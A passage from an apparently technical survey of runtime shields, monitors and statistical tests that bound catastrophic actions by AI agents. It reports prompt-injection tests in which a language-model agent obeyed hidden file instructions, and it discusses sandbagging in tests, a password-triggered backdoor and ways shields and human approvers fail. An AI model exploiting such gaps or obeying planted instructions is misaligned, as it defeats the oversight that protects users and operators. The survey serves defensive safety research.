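| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 | 12 |
| Hard | 0% | 100% | 6.1 | 7 |

Two of the reported averages are below the minimum, so the experiment can't have followed the published rule exactly, and its certificates may be weaker than 95%. None of the returned answers was invalid. Two common methods, one based on confidence and the other on agreement between answers, accepted nearly every question and made many errors on the hard ones.

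A 40% limit is very loose. With ε at 1%, the formula requires about 32,000 valid answers in a row, and lowering ε to 0.1% raises that to about 3.4 million. The margin comes from a version of Hoeffding's inequality, which demands more answers than necessary when the event is rare. If the operator fixes the number of answers in advance and none is invalid, an exact calculation needs only 299 answers for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%, though that is still a lot of computing for one request.

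The result also counts only the invalid answers that the verifier catches. The published procedure doesn't require the verifier to check the answer that the user receives, but if it can check 17 trial answers, it could check that one too. An agent could do the equivalent by generating many plans for one store, trying them on copies and also checking the plan that it is about to run.

Abstaining can lead to losses that the limit doesn't measure. Many of the hard questions had no answer, for example because they concerned future events, so the program was right to decline them. But it also declined half of the medium questions. When a file-cleaning agent refuses a store, somebody else has to clean it. If employees destroy a protected record 0.2% of the time and the agent would have done so 0.15% of the time, the refusal keeps the agent within its 0.1% limit but makes a loss more likely. A company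 should therefore track what happens to refused tasks and count those losses when it evaluates the whole system.

### Checking an estimator in use

A reliability plot compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. For a chance constraint, most of its bins should be close to ε, for example 0.01–0.03%, 0.03–0.1% and 0.1–0.3%. The plot should also show how many cases each bin contains. It takes 10,000 trials to see about ten losses among plans with a true risk of 0.1%, so most trials will have to run on copies of stores.

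Estimates can be badly wrong at the extremes even when the rest of the calibration plot looks reasonable. *HB-PVI* (2026) predicts whether adapting an activity-recognition model to a particular user will make it worse. For one type of adaptation, the cases with the highest predicted probability of harm, about 88%, turned out harmful least often, about 13% of the time. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a study of models that screen for unsafe content, separately counts the wrong decisions made with more than 90% confidence. With a 0.1% limit, the corresponding check is to count losses among plans that the estimator rated at least 99.9% safe.

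The cases should come from the deployed policy, after all its filters and choices. A random sample of possible plans would hide the missed plan in the example with 10,000 plans. Deployment data don't show which rejected plans were harmless, because the agent never runs them. The company can try a random sample of rejected plans on copies to find out whether the estimator is too cautious.

The company needs to recalibrate the estimator after any change that affects which plans the agent chooses, such as a new model, a new tool, different instructions or a longer search for plans. Recalibrating also changes the agent's choices, so the company has to check the estimates again on fresh runs. The first runs of a new policy are the riskiest, because nobody has yet calibrated the estimator on its choices. The company can do those runs on copies, or use a likelihood-ratio cap to keep the new policy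 close to the old one until it has enough data.

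## Enforcing the limit while a language-model agent runs

Recalibrating after every change is a lot of work when the language model changes every few months. The tools change more slowly, and a file system responds to a delete command the same way whichever model sent it. An operator can therefore enforce the limit at the interface between the agent and its tools, using a shield that checks each call before it runs. If the guarantee covers every way of choosing among the permitted calls, it still holds when the operator switches models.

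Baheri and Wei built a shield of this kind. The controller, which picks the next call, consists of the model, its instructions and the software around it. Their bound applies to the worst possible controller, which may use the whole transcript, choose at random or try to cause harm, so any other controller behind the same shield is at least as safe. The drawback is that an agent that would never destroy a protected record faces the same restrictions as one that is trying to.

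### From logs to a certificate

An engineer first chooses a few predicates, which are yes-or-no facts that summarize the transcript. For the file-cleaning agent, two could be "the backup is verified" and "a protected record is gone". Their true-or-false values together make up the state. The engineer also lists the types of tool call and the states each could lead to. One type, halt, ends the run and hands control to a person.

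A program estimates the probabilities from logs by counting how often each next state followed each combination of state and call. The agent that produced the logs reacted to earlier results, so how often a combination appears may depend on those results. For example, an agent might stop making a certain call after the first bad result. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a sample size n for each combination before anyone looks at the logs, and use exactly the first n results. If the logs contain fewer than n, the program assumes that the call could lead to any of its listed states with any probability.

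Each estimate gets a confidence set, which contains every distribution whose distance from the observed frequencies is at most

β = √( (2/n) ln((2^k − 2)R/δ) ).

Here k is the number of listed next states and R is the number of combinations. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true distribution lies in its set. Adding probability to one state means taking it from others, so at most β/2 probability can move toward harm.

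Suppose ε and δ are both 5%, there are 100 combinations, and a deletion either destroys a protected record or doesn't. The logs contain 20,000 deletions made after a backup check, four of which destroyed a record. The observed rate is 0.02% and β is 0.0288. Adding half of β to the observed rate shows that the true rate could be as high as 0.02% + 1.44% = 1.46%. Deletions without a backup check are too rare in the logs to reach their sample size, so their worst-case risk is 100%.

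The program then works backwards from the end of the run. At each step, it assumes that the agent makes the most dangerous permitted call and that the probabilities are the worst in the confidence set. Once the backup is verified, the risk is at most 1.46% with one call left, 2.90% with two and 4.32% with three. At the start of a four-call run, the backup is unverified and the bound is 100%, because the agent could delete at once. The program removes that option. The worst the agent can then do is check the backup (we assume the check always works) and delete three times. That risk is at most 4.32%, which is below ε, so the program can issue a certificate.

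In a larger problem, many different removals could bring the bound below ε. Baheri and Wei's program removes one call in one state at a time. It gives priority to removals that reduce the risk greatly, affect calls that a competent agent rarely makes, and leave a route to the goal. Baheri and Wei don't claim that the resulting shield forbids as little as possible. The search always ends with a certificate, because a shield that permits only halting has no risk. The operator can use the same logs to design the shield and to certify it, because the confidence sets don't depend on which calls the shield permits.

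Most of the 4.32% comes from uncertainty about the loss rate. If the observed rate is right, three deletions carry a risk of only 0.06%. To permit even one deletion per run at ε = 0.1%, this formula would require about 4.1 million logged deletions without a loss. An exact calculation for a log with no losses requires only about 7,600, so a different inequality would make strict limits far more practical.

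### The four assumptions

The proof needs four things to be true:

- Given the current state and call, the rest of the transcript doesn't affect what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, so a run that reaches an unsafe state stays there.
- The agent can halt safely from any state that isn't already unsafe.
- The result of a call doesn't depend on which controller made it.

The lists of possible next states must also be complete, because leaving out a possible state invalidates the guarantee. Including an impossible state only loosens the bound.

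Halting isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving an archive may leave the only copy in a temporary folder. The last assumption can fail if people are part of the environment, for example when an employee approves requests more readily from an agent with a good reputation. It can also fail if the call type omits something important, such as the path of the file to delete.

The assumption about the transcript is the hardest to meet, and Baheri and Wei calculate how much violating it raises the bound. Two transcripts that give the same state may lead to different distributions of the next state after the same call. If the distance between these distributions is never more than η, the bound on a run of T calls rises by at most Tη/2. For a run of 20 calls and a limit ε of 0.1%, Tη/2 alone equals the limit when η is 0.01%.

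No one could establish from an ordinary log that η is that small. The largest difference Baheri and Wei measured in their file-system experiment was 0.08, which is no more than chance would produce. But if η really were 0.08, the bound for a ten-call run could rise by 40 percentage points. A shield that blocks every listed route to harm avoids this increase, because changing the probabilities can't create a route that isn't on the list.

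### Tests on a grid and a file system

In the first environment, an agent crosses a grid of 49 cells from corner to corner and must avoid the nine in the middle. Moves go in the wrong direction 16% of the time. Baheri and Wei set the movement probabilities, so they could calculate the true risk of the worst controller. Without a shield, that controller enters the forbidden cells almost every time. With ε at 10% and 12,000 logged runs, the program certified a bound of 7.2%, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%.

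They then built a new shield from each of 100 datasets of 2,500 runs and 100 datasets of 12,000 runs. The true risk was within both the certificate and ε for all 200 shields. For each dataset size, 100 successes out of 100 imply a failure rate below about 3% at 95% confidence, which is consistent with the promised δ of 5%. The average true risk rose from 0.2% with the smaller datasets to 0.8% with the larger ones, because better estimates let the shield forbid fewer moves.

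In the second environment, an agent had to get confirmation and then change a production file. Certain sequences caused harm, such as gaining write access before confirmation and then deleting. Baheri and Wei built five shields from logs of 4,000 runs by a competent agent that never did this. They set ε at 5% and tested each shield against an adversarial controller.

| Shield | Certified bound | Risk with adversarial controller | Combinations forbidden |
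| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plug-in: treats observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent in the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than ten times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Confidence sets | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The plug-in shield gave a probability of zero to every harmful transition missing from the logs, so it certified zero risk and permitted everything. The shield with confidence sets treated those missing transitions as possible dangers. Its certified bound was also zero, well below the 5% limit, so in practice it worked as a set of bans that applied only in certain states.

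Baheri and Wei tested this last shield on seven controllers: the scripted agent, and three Qwen2.5 language models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) that were each run at two randomness settings. In about a quarter of the runs, a file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to do something harmful. Without the shield, the share of runs that ended unsafely ranged from 0% to 84.7%, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 runs ended unsafely. At 95% confidence, this puts the average unsafe rate below 0.29%, but the rate for any single controller, which had only 150 runs, is only known to be below 2%.

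The largest model was unsafe only when attacked. It followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked runs, and the shield prevented the harm each time without lowering the model's success rate of 55.3%.

These results support the theory, but they come from a sandbox with six tools, and its designers knew which facts mattered. A real agent can often write and run its own scripts. If "run a script" is one type of call, the shield would have to forbid it because it could lead to almost any state. The proof covers any controller, however capable, but only within the listed states and calls. Models more capable than those tested would also be better at finding effects that the predicates don't record.

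### When detectors make the same mistakes

Software can check with near certainty whether an agent has write access, but detectors that judge whether a document contains confidential data are sometimes wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and academic collaborators, describes a policy checker that works with the probability that such judgments are correct.

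Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the detectors' probabilities until the agent tries to share something, then apply one limit to the total. Applying a cutoff to each detector's output is simpler but can miss the combined risk. Suppose an agent wants to send two messages to an outside service, and a detector estimates a 45% chance that the first is confidential and a 25% chance that the second is. A 50% cutoff passes both, but the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%.

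The main example is an agent that redacts file A, merges the result with file B, copies the merged file and sends it to a vendor. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data and file B has a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

| Step | Chance of sensitive data if errors are independent | Highest possible chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redact file A | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 10% |
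| Merge with file B | 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2% | 10% + 20% = 30% |
| Copy and send | 27.2% | 30% |

In the worst case, the redaction tool fails only when file A is sensitive, which raises the first figure from 9% to 10%. The worst case for the merge is that a failed redaction and a sensitive file B never occur in the same run, so their probabilities add. If the company blocks anything with a leak probability of 30% or more, a checker that assumes independence lets the merged file through, while one that allows for any dependence blocks it.

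The gap is small here but can be much larger. If the agent redacts the same file twice with the same tool, a calculation that assumes independence gives a failure probability of 1%. But a tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true probability may still be 10%.

Dependence between safeguards can matter much more when any one of them can prevent a failure than when all of them must work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) proposes separate layers to check the agent's plan, its surroundings and its physical movements, and all three layers must work. If each works with 99% probability, all three work with at least 97% probability whatever the dependence, and with 97.03% if they are independent, so assuming independence barely raises the guarantee. Suppose instead that three detectors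 look for the same leak, each misses 1% of leaks and any one of them can stop it. If their misses are independent, one leak in a million gets through, but if all three miss the same leaks, one in 100 does. A company that relies on backup detectors should run them all on the same labeled cases and count how often they fail together.

### How the checker performed

Finding the worst dependence exactly requires checking every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which turns the task into a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves quickly. The semidefinite program drops some of the original restrictions, so its answer can be too high but never too low. An operator who knows that two errors are independent,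 or tend to occur together, can add that information to tighten the bound.

The checker was tested on 197 command sequences from one benchmark (InterCode) and 377 agent runs from another (ATBench). The table shows results for a limit of 20%. "Security" is the share of violations that the checker blocked, and "utility" is the share of blocks that were justified.

| Method | InterCode: security | InterCode: utility | ATBench: security | ATBench: utility |
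| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate cutoff for each detector | 71.6% | 98.6% | 83.5% | 100% |
| Simulation assuming independence | 60.0% | 100% | 88.4% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The new checker also caught every violation at limits of 50% and 80%, and its utility never fell below 98.3%. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for Praline. On a third set of tasks, about information leaking through a processor's memory, it was slower (1.9 seconds compared with 0.3).

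These figures measure how accurate the calculation was, and the experiment prevented no actual leaks. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the detectors' probabilities at random and counted a run as a violation if its exact worst-case risk was above the limit. They left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact risk was too hard to compute. Utility here doesn't measure how many tasks an agent would complete.

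Longer runs are a problem for the method. If an agent merges 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case bound reaches 100%. The true figure would be 64% if the files were independent and 2% if either all or none of them were sensitive. On long tasks, an operator who knows nothing about the dependence will therefore block nearly everything. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues made all the input files positively correlated and specified this in their checker, 98.2% of its blocks were justified, compared with only 60.6% for the simulation that assumed independence.

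The checker also relies on attackers being unable to influence when a detector fails. That is a strong assumption for documents from outside the company, because an attacker who writes one can look for wording the detector misses. A failure rate measured on ordinary documents then no longer applies.

### Three more approaches

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) also summarize runs with yes-or-no facts, but they model the agent and its environment together. From 30 recorded runs of a task, they estimate how often each state follows another. At every step, the monitor calculates the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe and intervenes if it is below a threshold, so a threshold of 90% permits an estimated risk of 10%. Because the estimates depend on the agent's behavior, changing its language model requires new recordings, whereas Baheri and Wei's shield can stay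 in place.

Thirty runs are too few for a guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the risk in their household tasks to within 10 percentage points, with δ at 5%, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. They present the monitor as a useful source of early warnings, and in driving simulations it warned of every violation in advance.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a proof of concept that keeps learning while the agent works. Applied to an agent that repairs software bugs, it estimates the probability of a successful repair and the number of steps still needed, and can alert a person when either crosses a threshold. Continuous learning helps the estimates keep up with changes in the agent. But the program has no confidence sets, so it gives a frequency based on three observations the same weight as one based on 3,000. If used to limit rare harm, it would repeat the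 plug-in shield's mistake of treating anything not yet observed as impossible.

Kim and colleagues' domain-agnostic framework limits the risk of each action or answer. A classifier labels the candidates as safe or unsafe, and a large set of labeled cases shows how often each label is wrong. The program then picks the best candidate whose estimated risk is below ε, or falls back on a default such as braking or declining to answer. In a simulated navigation task with 10 million labeled cases, the agent had three collisions in 10 million actions, while a standard method that earned about the same reward had between 1,000 and 3,000 collisions. The simulation had 10,000 episodes, so at most 0.03% of them contained a collision. No other experiment in this section measured a rate this far below 0.1%.

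The guarantee depends on the user supplying the share of candidate actions that are unsafe before the classifier filters them. Suppose the classifier passes 0.1% of unsafe actions and 90% of safe ones. An action that passes then has a 0.11% chance of being unsafe if half of all candidates are unsafe, and a 0.99% chance if 90% are. An attack or a new kind of task could change that share without anyone noticing. The proof also requires that similar inputs get similar scores and that the labeled cases cover the situations the agent will meet. In the text experiment, a larger language model supplied the labels treated as correct, so its errors affect the measured rate of harmful answers.

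| System | What the limit covers | Data | ε in the tests | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baheri and Wei | An unsafe state at any point in a run, for any controller | 2,500 to 12,000 logged runs | 5% and 10% | Yes, with δ = 5% |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | A policy violation in the run so far | Detector error rates, simulated in the tests | 20% to 80% | Yes, if the error rates are right |
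| Wang and colleagues | An unsafe state in the rest of the run | 30 runs per task or scenario | 10% to 70% | Not with this little data |
| Koohestani | Success and running time | Steps observed during use | Chosen by the user | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Each action or answer | 10 million labeled cases (navigation), 688,908 (text) | 0.001% and up (navigation), 0.1% (text) | Yes, if the user's figure and the other assumptions are right |

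The strictest values of ε apply to single actions, so they are less strict than they look. A limit of 0.001% per action guarantees only that the probability of a catastrophic action in an episode of 1,000 actions is at most 1%.

### Block, ask again or stop

When a shield rejects a call, it can end the run or let the agent try something else. Wang and colleagues compared ending the run with giving the agent a written warning and letting it decide what to do next. The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

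| Response | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent preserved most of the completed tasks, but 14.1% of runs still ended unsafely, more than the 10% that the threshold seems to permit. Stopping the agent looks much safer per run, but the difference is smaller per completed task, with about 25 unsafe runs for every 100 completed tasks when the monitor stops the agent and 29 when it warns. A company that keeps starting runs until all its work is done would therefore gain little safety from stopping the agent instead of warning it.

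A shield can also block the call and ask for another one. Baheri and Wei did this in their language-model tests, ending the run after four blocked calls in a row. Their guarantee still applies, because a forbidden call never runs however often the agent proposes it. Asking again raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate to 38.7%, from 3.3% without a shield. That model tended to request write access too early, and after being blocked it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, at its least random setting, always opened with the forbidden call and never succeeded.

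Retries are riskier when the shield relies on a detector that makes mistakes. If the detector independently misses 1% of harmful calls, an agent that tries 20 variations of a harmful call has an 18% chance of getting one through. The operator should cap retries and count all of them against the same limit.

Blocking an action may also push an agent toward other unsafe actions, as happened in a study of customer transactions that Dantas and colleagues describe. They rate the study's evidence at their lowest level of certainty, but recommend that a system respond to a violation with a safe alternative that still leads to the goal. Agent-C, a system in their survey, does this for single actions, and its agents completed more tasks as a result.

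### The cost of blocking too much

Small error rates add up over a run. If a shield wrongly blocks one harmless call in 50 and stops the run at the first block, it will cut short 55% of harmless runs that need 40 calls. In the driving tests by Wang and colleagues, the monitor's false alarm rate on safe recordings was 0% at a threshold of 30%, 75% at a threshold of 50%, and 100% at a threshold of 70%.

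Baheri and Wei's grid shield forbade 50.5% of the available combinations of cell and move, partly because the method used only the first n logged results for each combination. If it could have used all of them, the figure would have been 25.5%.

Operators often send blocked calls to a person for approval. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that this leads to approval fatigue. If nearly every request is harmless, people stop reading them, and the shield's protection then depends on someone who approves requests out of habit. Operators can check for this by occasionally including a test request that should be refused.

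### Signs that a shield is failing

A long record without incidents or blocks doesn't show that a shield works. With a competent agent, all five of Baheri and Wei's file-system shields had a 99% success rate and blocked no calls, including the two that gave no protection against an adversary. The certificates for those two were a better warning sign, because they listed zero risk even though the shields forbade nothing and the agent could obviously do damage in that environment.

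A call that leads to a state missing from its list of expected results is a clearer sign. The guarantee then no longer holds, even if nobody was harmed. Software can check for this after every call and halt the agent until an engineer has corrected the list.

Engineers can also use the logs to detect a missing predicate. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state still depended on the previous one, given the current state and the call. They found no dependence in any of the 15 file-system combinations with enough data. When they deliberately removed the predicate for confirmation, four of seven combinations failed the test. Only two of the seven failed when the comparison also included the previous call, which left less data for each case. The test can therefore detect a bad set of predicates, but passing it doesn't show that the set is good. An engineer who adds a predicate because of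 the test needs fresh logs for the new certificate.

The company also needs to explain any sudden change in the number of blocks. If blocks fall sharply after a model update, the new model may be better behaved, or it may be doing the same damage through calls that the shield permits. The block count would fall either way, so the company has to check for the forbidden event directly, in this case by trying to restore the protected records.

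## Testing whether a finished agent meets the limit

Suppose a company runs its finished file-cleaning agent, shield included, on N independently chosen copies of file stores. It then tries to restore every protected record and finds none missing. If the agent's true probability of losing a record is p, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np) when p is small. With confidence 1 − δ, the company can rule out every p that makes this chance smaller than δ, which leaves

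p ≤ ln(1/δ)/N.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic action per run is about 3 divided by the number of clean runs. Showing that an agent meets a limit ε of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million.

The company can accept one loss during the test if it decides to beforehand and does 4.74/ε runs instead of 3/ε. If it decided after seeing the loss, the agent would have two chances to pass, and an agent at the limit would pass more than 5% of the time.

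The failure-free test also rejects many agents that meet the limit. With 3/ε runs, an agent whose risk is half the limit passes only 22% of the time, and one whose risk is a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent's risk must be about 1/58 of the limit. A company that wants to keep good agents has to run a longer test that allows a few failures.

Testing more versions of an agent makes it more likely that one passes by chance. An agent exactly at the limit passes one test in twenty, so if a company tests 14 versions with that level of risk, there is a 51% chance that at least one passes. Dividing δ by 14 corrects for this and raises the requirement to 5.6/ε clean runs per version.

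### The argument against relying on tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing can't demonstrate the failure rates that aviation requires. Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure per billion flight-hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years on 1,000 machines.

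They also rejected the popular shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs. If three programs fail independently, each once in 1,000 runs, all three fail together once in a billion runs. But to confirm the independence, testers would have to measure how often all three fail together, which takes as many runs as testing the combination directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. Applied to separate runs, their argument is that if every value of p is equally plausible at first, then after N clean runs the chance that the next M runs are also clean is (N + 1)/(N + M + 1). When M equals N, this is about one half, so someone who starts with no other knowledge and sees a million clean runs should give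 only even odds that the next million will be clean.

Software agents are easier to test than aircraft because many copies can run at once. As with sampled scenarios, it is harder to find enough independent, realistic file stores to test them on. Some limits are still too strict to test in practice. A yearly limit of 1% spread over a billion actions allows a risk of one in 100 billion per action, and demonstrating that would take 300 billion actions without a catastrophe.

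### Prior evidence and staged deployment

One reply is that testers rarely start with no knowledge. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the shield makes a loss impossible and, if it doesn't, consider every loss rate equally plausible. After 1,000 clean runs, they should put the chance of any loss in the next million runs at about 0.01%.

This figure depends heavily on what the engineers assume about a faulty shield. If they expect it to lose a record once in 10,000 runs, then 1,000 clean runs are weak evidence that the shield works. The chance of a loss in the next million runs would still be 9.1%, only slightly below the 10% chance they initially gave of the shield being faulty. Prior evidence therefore helps most when it rules out rare faults. A proof that the software can't issue a certain command can do this, but an engineer's general confidence in the design can't.

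A company can also deploy the agent in stages, starting with a few customers and adding more as clean runs accumulate. The customers' own file stores then replace the realistic ones the company would otherwise have to find. But under Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, after N clean runs, the next N carry about an even chance of a loss. Going from N runs to 10N carries a 90% chance, however many stages the company uses. Stages let the company stop after the first loss, before the same fault destroys records for everyone.

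Staged deployment suits harms that a company can survive once and detect quickly. It is awkward even for the file store, because the definition of a loss includes a sixty-day wait, so each stage has to last at least that long. It is unsuitable for a catastrophe that must never happen, because it may reveal the problem only after the first failure.

### Testing one step at a time

Decomposition, which tests each step of a failure separately, can save far more tests. Suppose a record is lost only if the agent skips the backup check and the recycle folder then fails. If about 1,500 tests of each step show no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the probability of both failures is at most one in a million. Testing the whole process would take three million runs. The recycle folder tests have to start from situations in which the agent really has skipped the check, because the folder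 may be more likely to fail in those.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what we can conclude from such tests when an agent can keep trying. They consider an agent attempting a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, in which it must pass several milestones in order. Evaluators start the agent just before each milestone and record whether it passes it. A "clean sheet" means the agent failed every time, which is the reassuring result.

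One paper applies its method to a published evaluation in which two older Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. It uses these results to estimate how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at one milestone counts as an attempt.

| What happens after a failure | Attempts covered by the 1% bound |
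| --- | --- |
| The agent returns to the start | 169 |
| The agent keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

Ten failures at each milestone are still consistent with a success probability of 8.8% at all four. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of this for any particular four attempts is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. A series of B attempts contains B − 3 such sequences, so the union bound keeps the total below 1% for up to 169 attempts. (A more precise, computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185.)

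If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the bound can establish that the agent meets the limit for at most ten attempts.

Evaluators need fewer tests if each failure resets the agent's progress, and the difference grows with the number of attempts. To certify that an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of completing a catastrophic action over a million attempts, they would need about 1,200 clean tests if failures reset progress and about 16 million if they don't. An operator can therefore make the same test results cover many more attempts by wiping the agent's workspace and memory and revoking its credentials after each failure. The reset is incomplete if the agent can still read notes it left itself or use a password it found earlier.

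All these numbers depend on the agent being no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the tests, at every milestone and after any history. The tests don't check this, and it isn't enough for it to hold on average. Suppose a leaked password makes every milestone easy in 8% of deployments, and the agent always fails in the rest. Tests that each start in a fresh environment would find an 8% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.004%, but the true chance of completing the task is 8%.

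The assumption also fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts or deliberately performs worse in tests. The model separately requires that the agent have no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and others, who found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Testers can also make a rare event happen more often and correct the estimate for the change, instead of dividing the event into steps. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this for harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next word. When it chose its words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once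 with 74% of the requests.

Angell and colleagues find rare harmful answers with fewer samples by making an unsafe copy of the model, shifting its internal activations away from refusal. They then use importance sampling, which means they sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose 10% of the copy's answers are harmful and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's risk is then 0.01%. In 500 samples, the copy would give about 50 harmful answers, while the original would probably give none.

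The estimates are correct on average, but any one of them can be far too low if the original can do harm in a way that the copy rarely does. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by having the original finish answers that the copy began. They compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per request, but left out requests for which those samples contained no harm. The comparison therefore doesn't test their lowest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion.

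Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimated risk. Rewording one request without changing its meaning raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. If one user in 1,000 chose the second wording, the average risk would be about 200 times the estimate from testing only the first.

The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. For an agent, the weight given to a run would be a product over all its steps. Such products can become extreme on long tasks, as with the likelihood-ratio caps in Conformal Policy Control.

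### Events too rare to sample

An earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), examined randomness in the input instead of the answer. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a very small model, given random text, would rank a particular word as the most likely to come next. They chose words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs, and then tested estimation methods using only 65,536 runs each.

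The most accurate methods searched for inputs that made the model produce the target word, then reweighted them. Another method split the model's internal activations into two parts and combined parts from different runs, producing 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones. This method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this comparison used information no real tester would have. A search that found no trigger gave an estimate of zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Without that adjustment, the searches often give zero for the rarest words. This is the worst possible error when testing against a safety limit, because an estimate of zero meets any ε.

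Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the activations that come closest to producing the word and makes slightly altered copies of them for the next stage. If each stage keeps the top tenth, a one-in-a-billion event takes nine stages. This method was less biased than recombining activations. But recombination did better when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate. An operator enforcing a limit would probably prefer recombination too, since overestimating the risk is safer.

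A more basic weakness of searching is that it can fail to find an input even when the probability of the resulting behavior is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. If an agent misbehaved only after seeing a secret password, a search might never find the password. Methods that extrapolate from activations could in principle still detect the risk, but so far researchers have tested them only on single words and tiny models.

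### From a thousand queries to 100,000

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst query in a large deployment is to produce a specified harmful answer. They measure this probability, p, for each query in a test set. They then take the ten highest values and fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest p in a larger deployment.

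Let p be the probability that a query produces a harmful answer. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least one in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries has halved −ln p. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a p of at least 1%, and one in 100,000 will have a p of at least 10%. A test with 1,000 queries might produce no harmful answers, even though a deployment 100 times larger would include a query that produces one 10% of the time.

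In the main experiments on harmful chemical and biological instructions, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most were much closer, so a minority must have been very far off. About a third were too low. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. That assumption would fail if attackers changed their questions after seeing the model's answers.

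### Searching for unsafe runs

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes BOA, a program that searches the tree of things an agent might do. BOA extends possible outputs a few words at a time, carries out tool calls in a test environment and uses another model to judge the results. It ignores runs that are much less likely than a typical run of the same length.

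Llama-3.1-70B had an average safety score of 0.88 on prompts that four models had all handled safely when they always chose the most likely next word. Lin and colleagues define the score as a share of probability, but in their experiments they report the share of explored runs that the judge labeled safe. Because BOA's search favors branches that look unsafe, a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that 12% of the model's runs would be unsafe. The runs that the search ignores may also add up to a substantial probability, even though each is unlikely. BOA is therefore better suited to finding unsafe runs than to checking a limit.

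In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues also search a tree of possible answers, but they add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a guaranteed lower bound. For one request, the bound was 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of generated words found no harmful answers and showed only that the probability of harm was likely below 10%.

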